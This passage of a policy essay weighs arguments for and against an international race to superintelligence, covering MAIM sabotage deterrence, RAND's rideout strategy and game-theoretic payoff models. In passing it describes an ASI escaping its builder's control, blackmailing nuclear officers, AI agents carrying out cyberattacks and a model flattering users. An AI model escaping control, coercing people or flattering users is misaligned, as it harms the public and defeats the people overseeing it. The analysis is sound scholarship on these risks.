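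Fearon accepts that coming second could harm a state. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers have to cross open ground. Still, a state could lose something it badly wanted without losing its independence, and governments have gone to war over much less than Taiwan.

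### Reasoning about what nobody can imagine

Fearon is impatient with people who give ASI whatever power their argument needs. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If ASI could do anything physics allows, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

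Fearon focuses on what ASI couldn't do. It couldn't predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It also couldn't predict whether the United States and China will be at war in a particular year, because too much depends on details that nobody can observe. And it couldn't easily change how large organisations work, because their members want different things and keep much of what they know to themselves.

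The one large exception is an ASI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of a country's nuclear weapons. Fearon admits that he is "not sure what could be done" in that case. He thinks universal mind control is fanciful, but blackmailing a few dozen officers wouldn't require it and is close to the methods that Yudkowsky and Soares expect an ASI to use.

Rendall and colleagues object to a different passage, in which Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something they can't yet conceive of. They take him to be dismissing the threat for this reason, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, hardly anyone could have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. People speculating about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

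The reply is correct, but it leaves most of Fearon's paper unanswered. His case for deterrence is that many things would have to go right in a first strike, and that the other side could cheaply add more. Someone who expects ASI to overcome all this needs to explain why, or at least say that they are guessing. The comparison with gorillas is also a problem for racers, because if people can no more predict ASI's powers than gorillas could predict rifles, an American government can't be confident that ASI would disarm China.

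Rendall and colleagues argue more convincingly that a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to disarm it may still be quick to attack in a crisis. Karl Mueller, a RAND strategist, likewise argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. He advises a country that is ahead not to oversell its AI if its rival is nervous. The American government may find this advice hard to follow, because many of the claims about AI come from companies that want to impress investors.

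Mueller also suggests that China might not mind coming second. It could let the Americans pay for the early development, copy the results, and hope to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. A Chinese government that thought this way would have little reason to race. If the United States raced anyway, it would be taking the risk for both countries' benefit.

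### How far ahead is far enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racers picture AI progress as a staircase with one special step. Whoever reaches that step can dominate everyone below it, including a rival on the step just beneath. But there may be no such step. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival stuck at level 15 and still be unable to dominate one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead, and they give several reasons why a large lead would be hard to get:

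- Following is often easier than leading. A company that is behind can train its own model on the answers of a better one.
- Spies can steal the leading model. On a five-level scale of security, where level five would stop the best-funded state attackers, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three.
- A rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could sabotage the leader's data centres.

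Supporters of racing may answer that an intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a huge one within months. It might, but someone would have to stay in control while AI systems rapidly designed their successors. Otherwise, no state would hold any decisive advantage that resulted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't consider these arguments conclusive, and security could certainly improve. They only modestly lower their estimate of what racing alone is worth.

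Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, also expect the major powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models compete with Western ones despite American restrictions on chip exports. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they could be wrong about this if one country begins to automate AI research before the others.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic than Katzke and Futerman about inspections, because they don't expect the most advanced AI to be a separate project that inspectors could examine. They see AI as more like electricity, which improves nearly every weapon and business. They therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on special hardware so that others could tell it from civilian AI.

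Vaynman and Volpe concede in a note that their cartel could fail if the first state to reach AGI gained a massive advantage, because every member would be too tempted to cheat. States would therefore find an agreement easiest to keep when being first brings little advantage, but they would also need it least then.

### Inventing it first or using it best

The comparison with electricity gives another reason to doubt the value of finishing first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in a book that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through many parts of the economy rather than by dominating a few new industries (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund). The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares this to a marathon that most people mistake for a sprint.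 Japan, for instance, led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where businesses of all kinds were adopting computers.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea to armed forces, with electricity as their main example. They argue that such a technology affects military power broadly but late, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this work to question whether a lead in AI would quickly bring military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been slower than progress in software.

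The slow adoption of past technologies may be a poor guide to ASI if much of the delay came from people learning how to use them. Factory owners took decades to work out that they should rebuild their factories around electric motors, whereas an ASI might draw up the new floor plan, design the robots and write the training manual in an afternoon. History is a better guide if the delay came from construction, or from persuading people who would lose from the change.

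Ding's argument implies that a state that doubts it could control ASI can become more powerful without building it, by spreading the AI it already knows how to control through its hospitals, factories and armed forces. Tegmark could use this reasoning to support his case for tool AI. But the advice is dangerous if the state gets π wrong, because a country that has spread AI this widely has far more to lose if it finds that it can't switch the AI off.

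### Would going faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when each government knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close its rival is. States that are unsure about each other tend to assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, the Americans and the Soviets went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other's intentions. Kreps therefore wants the period before AGI to be short.

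Kreps also hopes that AGI would help governments understand one another. For example, it could forecast how a blockade would affect the target country's politics, or warn a president that the other side will read a military exercise as preparation for war. If both sides relied on similar forecasts, they would misread each other less often.

This argument supports speed, but it does little to support a race. Kreps assumes that rivals can roughly judge each other's progress from published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She grants that a state that was open while its rival stayed secretive could lose out. Two governments that each believed the winner would take everything would surely hide what they could, and a fast secret race might be more frightening than a slow one.

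Kreps also treats AGI as a tool for prediction and planning, "not an artificial person". She discusses the danger that it will make mistakes and that officials will trust it too much, but not the danger that it will have its own goals. If π is low, hurrying through the uncertain period only makes the loss of control come sooner. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, but Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even if no one hurries.

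Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks speed is the problem. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies were giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Some of that change may reflect experience, but companies were also releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

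He worries that when armed forces work under the same pressure, automated systems on two sides could react to each other so quickly that a war would begin before anyone understood why. Trading programs crashed the American stock market in a similar way for a few minutes in 2010. A state could also lose control of its most advanced AI.

Brundage's evidence counts against the hope that competitors would race less if they had less to gain from winning. The AI companies cut those corners to win customers, and they didn't need to believe they would rule the world to do so. He also does not expect the United States to get far ahead, because he thinks other states can steal what American companies build. A government could accept all of Fearon's arguments and still race for growth, prestige or better drones.

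### A smaller prize and a smaller disaster

If ASI can't dominate a nuclear power, a state gains less by winning the race and loses less by coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that defeat then "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the other countries can hold out together and may catch up. "Better dead than Red" becomes a much weaker argument, since the losers wouldn't necessarily come under communist rule.

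This doubt also weakens the argument that the most careful state should finish first, which depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else from building ASI. Without a decisive advantage, the winner can't do that. A careless state can still build its own ASI a year later, and the world will then face the risks from both systems.

But the same doubts should make people less afraid of losing control. An ASI too weak to defeat China for the United States may also be too weak to overpower the United States. The government in the earlier example counts losing control as a loss of 100 and defeat as a loss of 50, so it accepts up to a 50% risk of losing control when it is otherwise certain to be defeated. If Fearon persuades it that defeat would be a loss of only 10, it should accept at most a 10% risk. If he also persuades it that losing control would be a loss of only 20, the limit goes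 back up to 50%, and the government has as much reason to build as it had before, though less is at stake.

A sceptic who wants to discourage racing has to show that doubts about ASI's power reduce the expected benefit of winning more than the expected harm from losing control. There are some reasons to think they do. A government that wants to dominate its rival also has to survive the attempt, so the threat of nuclear retaliation against its cities deters it. An uncontrolled ASI might have no cities or citizens to lose, and it might not care what happened to any country, including the one that built it. It would also start inside its builder's networks, whereas a foreign enemy would have to break in.

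Destruction is also easier than conquest. Fearon worries less about a great power with ASI than about small groups, which AI could help to design deadly, infectious diseases. States have seldom used such weapons, partly because the diseases might infect their own people, but an ASI wouldn't catch them.

On the other side, the obstacles that slow down a government with ASI would also slow down an ASI acting alone, which at first would still depend on people for electricity and physical work. If the ASI needed months to become dangerous, people would have some chance to notice.

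The strategists in the volume mostly leave this question open. Fearon says that he has no "considered views" on AI with its own agency. In a footnote, Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI will seize military forces and start wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. The strategists make a good case that the racers exaggerate what states might do to each other with AI, but that case doesn't address uncontrolled AI and so offers no reassurance about it.

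### Riding it out

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy is the policy that best fits these doubts. Inspired by the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry harder to cripple, so that a rival has less reason to attack it. They also propose developing ways to counter a rival's AI-equipped forces as those forces change. The United States would continue to develop AI, but the country's safety wouldn't depend on coming first.

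Others at RAND have similar ideas. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that American AI strategy should centre on resilience and risk management because countries are competing in several contests at once. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also proposes mutual restraint and assurances between the powers as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

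All this is sensible if ASI leaves time for countermeasures. If ASI arrives suddenly and can disarm a nuclear power, a state that planned to withstand the transition will have prepared for the wrong scenario. The strategy also leaves open whether the United States should build an ASI it can't control, because it protects a country from the consequences of losing a race, and a country that won by building such an ASI could still ruin itself.

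Some kinds of resilience, such as backup power stations, stocks of vaccines and nuclear systems with no outside connections, would help against a hostile ASI whoever built it. Spreading computing work over many data centres protects it from an enemy, but it would also make an escaped ASI harder for its builder to shut down, as it did for the saboteurs in Jack Clark's story.

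## Whether an uncontrollable system has value as a threat, and how rivals would respond

A state might want an ASI it couldn't control simply to frighten other states. If releasing the system would ruin everybody, rivals should be willing to make large concessions to prevent that. Nobody could control an all-out nuclear war either, yet governments have used the fear of one to protect West Berlin, among other things.

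The idea that a danger nobody fully controls can work as a threat comes from Cold War strategy. The economist Thomas Schelling and the physicist Herman Kahn both worked at RAND, and in 1960 each published a book that helps explain when such a danger is useful to its owner.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asks how a state can credibly threaten to do something that would destroy it too. If an American president had promised to start a nuclear war over West Berlin, Soviet leaders could have reasoned that no sane president would go through with it. Schelling proposes threatening a *risk* of war instead. A government can move troops, put bombers on alert and let a crisis become harder to manage. An accident or a panicking officer could then start a war that nobody chose, and both sides know it. Schelling calls this a "threat that leaves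 something to chance". He later compared it to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff, where neither can credibly threaten to jump but one can frighten the other by dancing closer to the edge.

An ASI project looks well suited to this kind of threat, because its owner only has to promise to keep working until it gets what it wants, not to destroy the world. Suppose each further month of work carries a 1% chance of losing control, both sides count ruin as a loss of 100, and the builder demands a concession worth 5 to each of them. Over six months the risk adds up to about 6%, an expected loss of about 6, so a rival that expects the builder to hold out that long should concede at once. But the builder runs the same risk for a prize of 5, so it has just as much reason to give up. As in Fearon's account of nuclear crises, the winner is the side that cares more about the matter in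 dispute, or that more convincingly appears to care.

The dancing climber also has to be able to step back, because the other climber has no reason to give in if the danger will continue regardless. Likewise, a builder can use its project to win concessions only while it can still stop the project. Once it has released an ASI that nobody can shut down, no concession would make the rival any safer.

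A state can make this threat without having a superintelligence, as long as its rivals believe it is about to build one. The rivals would want proof that the project had stopped for good, since otherwise the builder could restart it a year later and ask for more. Proving this would take the same inspections as a treaty.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn imagines a device that could kill everyone on Earth, wired to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device without human approval. Kahn listed six qualities of a good deterrent and thought the machine did very well on the first five. He rejected it because it failed on the sixth, control. If deterrence broke down, the machine would kill far too many people, and no human would make the final decision. Kahn found that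 nearly everyone he discussed it with agreed, except a few scientists and engineers who cared only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

An ASI that nobody can control does worse than the machine:

| Kahn's criteria | Doomsday machine | ASI project that the builder can still stop | Released ASI that nobody controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes | To those who believe in the danger | To those who believe in the danger |
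| Inexorable | Yes | No, the builder can back down | Yes, but whatever rivals do |
| Persuasive | Yes | Doubtful | No, since giving in changes nothing |
| Cheap | Fairly | No | No |
| Unlikely to go off by accident | Yes, in Kahn's view | No | It has already gone off |
| Controllable | No | For now | No |

Kahn's machine at least distinguishes between a country that attacks and one that doesn't. A released ASI wouldn't, so it couldn't deter anything.

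A state might instead finish its ASI, keep it sealed off, and threaten to release it if anyone invaded. This is closer to Kahn's machine, but the state would have to contain a system much smarter than the people guarding it. The United States and China would gain little from this threat, because their nuclear weapons already deter invasion without the risk of escape. It might appeal more to a weak state that has no nuclear weapons but has a stolen model it could run on a few chips.

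The Soviet "dead hand" is the closest thing to a doomsday machine that anyone is known to have built. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but by most accounts it still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

### The weapon that Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. This looks like the precedent that opponents of an ASI race need. Without waiting for a treaty, a great power gave up a weapon because it couldn't control it.

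Poor controllability was one reason Nixon renounced biological weapons, but there were others. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and sunlight and wind can spoil an attack, so commanders couldn't rely on them. Biological weapons were also cheap, which made them more useful to poor countries than to the United States, so Washington had an interest in discouraging them. Nixon was also being criticized for the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing germ warfare was popular and gave up little. Above all, he didn't need biological weapons as a deterrent because he had nuclear ones. He told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

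The danger of an epidemic probably mattered less to Nixon's decision than his announcement suggests. The US Army had mostly chosen diseases that rarely spread from person to person, such as anthrax and tularemia. Concern about control had therefore shaped the arsenal before Nixon gave it up.

The case supports Kahn's judgement that a state with a good deterrent shouldn't want an uncontrollable one as well. It is weaker evidence about a state that thinks ASI would let it dominate the world, because nuclear weapons can't do that. The Soviet Union, moreover, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme and worked on smallpox, which is highly contagious. An American government therefore can't assume that its rivals will reject a weapon just because Americans do.

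### How MAIM would work

A rival that believes in the danger doesn't have to pay the builder to stop. It can break the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built MAIM on the expectation that states would do this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics:

1. If the builder keeps control of its ASI, its rivals are at its mercy, whatever it has promised them.
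2. If the builder loses control, its rivals share in the ruin.
3. Rivals are able to stop the project. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a hostile power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.
4. Rivals therefore threaten to sabotage it. They would start with covert sabotage, then move up to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, in the end, attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.
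5. Each state expects this and doesn't make a bid for dominance. To avoid attacks by mistake, states also agree on inspections.

The first two steps mean that a rival has reason to object whatever π is, because it loses even if the builder keeps control. If China counts American dominance as a loss of 50 and ruin as a loss of 100, its expected loss from an American project is 95 when π is 10% and 55 when π is 90%. If American officials proved that they could control their ASI, they would reassure Beijing only partly, because China would still expect a loss of 50 from American dominance.

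The threat also has to take effect before the ASI is finished. Tan contrasts this with the Cold War, when a country that had suffered a nuclear attack could still strike back. The more destructive a nuclear war would be, the more a country had to expect from a first strike for it to be worth attempting. In Tan's model of the AI race, nobody can strike back against a leader with a controlled AGI, because that leader dominates everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

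They recommend that states discuss red lines, agree on which forms of sabotage are more serious, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing for a breakout. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* takes the last recommendation further. It suggests that a government that wanted MAIM to work might deliberately use weaker cybersecurity than the best available, so that its rivals could see what it was doing and disrupt it without missiles.

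### Knowing when to attack

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped write the draft treaty discussed earlier, tests MAIM against seven conditions from the general theory of deterrence. There must be a red line that a state can't avoid crossing on its way to ASI. Its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and they must have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the builder hopes to gain, and the builder must base its decisions on such comparisons.

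Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no people involved. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. He also argues that because AI speeds up AI research gradually, a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Later events support his argument. By September 2026 AI was already speeding up its own development, as Amodei warned, but people were still involved, so nobody had clearly crossed the line.

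Rivals may be unable to tell when a state has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. This is the main objection to MAIM in Abecassis's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. Foreign spies have to judge all this from a distance. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept inspections, but a rival would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could instead threaten something easier to find, such as power stations, but Abecassis calls that a form of blackmail.

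Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce ASI, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have hinted that the United States could respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

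That is a good reply to the demand for precision, but it only partly answers the problem of observation. Everyone would notice a blackout, even if they disagreed about the response, whereas a laboratory that took the last few researchers out of its training process might look the same from outside. Abecassis would therefore move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or building large data centres. Rivals could watch for those, but states would also have to give up some useful AI.

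### Whether sabotage would stop anything

Stuxnet, probably the most famous act of industrial sabotage by software, damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI hardware would be harder to sabotage because different companies run different machines in different places, and someone who noticed the attack could turn off the power. If saboteurs corrupted a training run, developers could go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly.

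Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, doubt that missiles would work either. Summarising their criticism, Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could also prevent the attack.

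A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing the model also counts as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft does help a country that fears domination, but if π is low, it leaves two countries with a system that neither can control.

Rehman and his colleagues also argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try and see whether the sabotage succeeds. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter a state only if trying would leave it worse off than holding back. Abecassis thinks this will push states from attacks on AI projects towards broader punishment, which is more dangerous.

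Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the builder goes ahead. The builder would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which takes resources from research even if no attack comes. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could persuade it to choose safer ones. And a state that refused inspections and built fortifications would reveal its plans to everyone. These are reasons to expect a slower and more visible race, but they don't rule one out. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, don't believe any state would press on regardless of the consequences.

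### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney mainly worry that the victim can deter the saboteurs. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that before attacking an American data centre, and might prefer to risk American dominance. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

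They also list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable attack, a known attacker and a reliable counterstrike, and argue that MAIM lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this applies the standards of a retaliatory policy to a preemptive one. They are right that a builder has reason to fear sabotage even if it will never know who did it, but the saboteur still has to fear being found out. The comparison with Iran further weakens their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

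States have often failed to stop rivals from gaining dangerous weapons. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, cites North Korea, which bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. MAIM requires each side to believe that the other takes superintelligence seriously and will act accordingly. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change in response to events, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

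Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in MAIM. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. The estimates are guesses, but they show how someone can think each step is more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

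Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study the political pressures that could lead to war and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. If so, the first state to build AGI may itself start a war soon after building it.

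Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than an intelligence explosion would bring. Taiwan adds to the risk, because it produces many of the world's advanced chips and a war could already start over it.

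Even if a deliberate attack is unlikely, a state could still attack by mistake. Rehman and his colleagues fear that under MAIM each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger and that MAIM at least offers ways to manage it. Mazarr thinks the danger may be much smaller, because superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will force a rival to attack or surrender.

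### What the prospect of attack costs the builder

A builder that expects an attack pays for guards, secrecy and spare data centres in advance. It may also lose the project, end up at war, or both. How much these costs and risks should discourage it depends on π in a way that is easy to get wrong.

The table gives the lowest π at which building beats holding back for a state whose rival will hold back if it does. In this example, the state counts a controlled ASI as a gain of 50, ruin as a loss of 100, a war as a loss of 60 and the project itself as a loss of 1. Sabotage stops half of the projects it targets before anyone deploys an ASI.

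| What the builder expects from its rival | Lowest π that justifies building |
|---|---|
| No response | 67% |
| Sabotage, with no chance of war | 68% |
| Sabotage, with a 5% chance of war | 72% |
| Sabotage, with a 25% chance of war | 88% |

Sabotage alone hardly changes the decision, as Rehman and his colleagues would expect, because it halves both the chance of winning and the chance of ruin. When π is zero, successful sabotage leaves the builder better off. With a 5% chance of war, the builder's expected loss falls from 101 to 54, though the builder would have lost nothing by holding back.

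The risk of war matters most. The builder faces it whether or not the ASI would have obeyed, starting as soon as rivals take the project seriously. A government can reduce the risk of sabotage by guarding its data centres better, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if covert sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. The builder would then be more likely to finish its ASI, but also more likely to have to fight a nuclear power first.

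## Whether a disaster shared by all still deters the builder

A state can avoid the war its ASI project might provoke by not starting the project, but a rival's ASI could still ruin it as thoroughly as its own could. So people who agree about π, and about how terrible losing control would be, still disagree about whether the danger of shared ruin gives a state any reason to hold back. Several economists, philosophers and mathematicians have modeled this question formally.

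### How the cost of ruin cancels

Tan, a finance researcher who published a model of the race in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026, argues that the size of the disaster gives a state no reason at all. In the model, two states race until one of them, the leader, deploys ASI. If the leader keeps control, the ASI is worth V, and the other state, the follower, gets a share S of that. If the leader loses control, both states suffer D. Only the leader pays the cost of building, I. The expected payoffs are:

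- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), the project costs 1, ruin is a loss of 100, a controlled ASI is worth 100, and π is 0.1. The leader expects to gain 10 from a controlled ASI, lose 90 from ruin and pay 1 for the project, for a total of −81. The follower expects −90. Both expect large losses, but leading is still better by 9.

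The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same for both states, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following (the cancellation effect). Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 10 in this example. This threshold would still be 10 if D were a million.

Leading beats following from V = 10, but the leader's own payoff doesn't become positive until V reaches 910. Anywhere between those values, each state would deploy to pre-empt the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Its edges depend heavily on π:

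| π | Leading beats following from V = | Leading is worth its risk from V = |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12 |

In the model, the leader has no reason to build an ASI that is certain to escape. If π is zero, the leader pays for the project and wins no prize, however large V is. But if π is even 1%, a prize worth 100 times the cost of the project is enough. That ratio isn't outlandish. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year, roughly 100 times the $200 billion a year in a 2023 forecast of private investment in it.

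Tan also shows that the suicide region widens as ruin gets worse. If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the upper edge moves from 910 to 9,010. The lower edge stays at 10, so a worse disaster doesn't make anyone deploy sooner, but it does make more of the deployments that would have happened anyway bad bets.

### If the rival might not build

All of this assumes that if the state doesn't deploy, its rival will. Tan defends this assumption by saying the race is already under way, so the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

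Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*. (This is simple arithmetic on Tan's payoffs with S at zero, and not a result in the paper.) A state that abstains then expects to lose only *q*(1 − π)D, so building pays only if:

πV − I > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)D

The left side is what the state expects to gain by building, after paying for the project. The right side is the expected ruin that its building adds. That is zero only if *q* is exactly 1. Below that, D matters, and it soon matters a great deal. With V at 100 and π at 0.1, a state needs to be this sure of its rival before it builds:

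| Cost of ruin (D) | Building pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 |

The worse the disaster, the more certain a state has to be that somebody else will cause it anyway to justify building the AI itself. It's hard to see how an American official could be 99% sure of that, especially if, as Rendall and colleagues conclude, only Washington has so far promoted the idea of a race to ASI.

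Racers could object that these payoffs understate the harm of defeat. A follower whose rival keeps control gets zero, although the paper describes defeat as a loss of sovereignty. The objection is fair, but correcting the payoffs changes the result less than one might expect. If defeat is as bad as ruin, with a loss of 100 for each, the state in the second row should build when *q* is above 0.81 instead of 0.9.

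In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan calls the shared risk of extinction a "cost of doing business" and says that states will race because they see guaranteed defeat as worse. That is a claim about what governments prefer, much like "better dead than Red". The cancellation effect holds without that preference, but only if defeat is guaranteed.

Tan's contrast with nuclear deterrence depends on the same assumption. The formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth its risk is the same one that gives 910 here, except that π stands for the chance of disarming the enemy. The severity of the disaster drops out of the calculation for the AI race only because a state that waits gets somebody else's ASI. If anything held the rival back, such as a treaty or its own fear of losing control, 910 would apply to ASI as well.

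Tan accepts something close to this when discussing inspections. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from being able to deploy, the leader can ignore the pressure to pre-empt and weigh the risk on its merits. But a state that is behind and can see that its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unfinished system "in self-defense".

### The saviour premium

So far both states have had the same π. If a state thinks that its own chance of keeping control is higher than its rival's, D comes back into the comparison, but now it favours building. With S at zero, the advantage of leading over following becomes:

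π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the value a state places on saving everybody, itself included, from a more careless builder. With D at 100, a state that thinks it is one percentage point safer than its rival has a premium of 1, which is enough by itself to justify the project. With D at 1,000, an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The government that most fears ruin can therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as it thinks it is slightly safer than its rival.

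This is an algebraic form of the argument for letting the more careful builder win, and it has the same weakness, because both governments can believe they are the more careful one. The term can also be negative, although governments rarely say that a rival is safer. With π_self at 0.1 and D at 100, a state that considered its rival five points safer should wait until V reaches 60, not 10.

The premium, too, assumes that the rival will build. In the earlier example, the United States has a 70% chance of keeping control and China has 50%. If the United States builds ASI, the risk of ruin is 30%. If it abstains, the risk is half the chance that China builds. So an American ASI makes the world safer only if China is more than 60% likely to build one.

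Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating. Tan doubts it, because it would raise estimates of D, which cancels out, or even increase the saviour premium. But a disaster might also lower each government's confidence in its own π, or persuade it that its rival was frightened too, and either would weaken the case for building. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, but Trump still spoke of winning.

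### When a careful state can still win

Roussel and colleagues find that ruin can deter a state even if its rival is certain to race. In their model, a state that pauses still moves toward ASI, but more slowly. It may reach ASI first, and if it does, nobody is ruined. Pausing therefore reduces the total risk, which abstaining in Tan's model can't do when the rival is sure to deploy.

In one of their cases, the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. (They measure this uncertainty with a parameter, σ, set here at 0.1.) A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Their formulas then give these chances:

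| The state | Its rival | Chance that the state wins safely | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% |
| Races | Pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Pauses | Races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Races | Races | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 19.5 percentage points to the state's chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the chance of ruin. Racing is then the worse choice if ruin is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points and the chance of ruin by only 2.74 points. Pausing is then worthwhile only if ruin is more than about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

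Those two thresholds separate three of the paper's four strategic worlds. Below 1.6, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma (Trust), and above 8.9, both pause (Safe Harmony).

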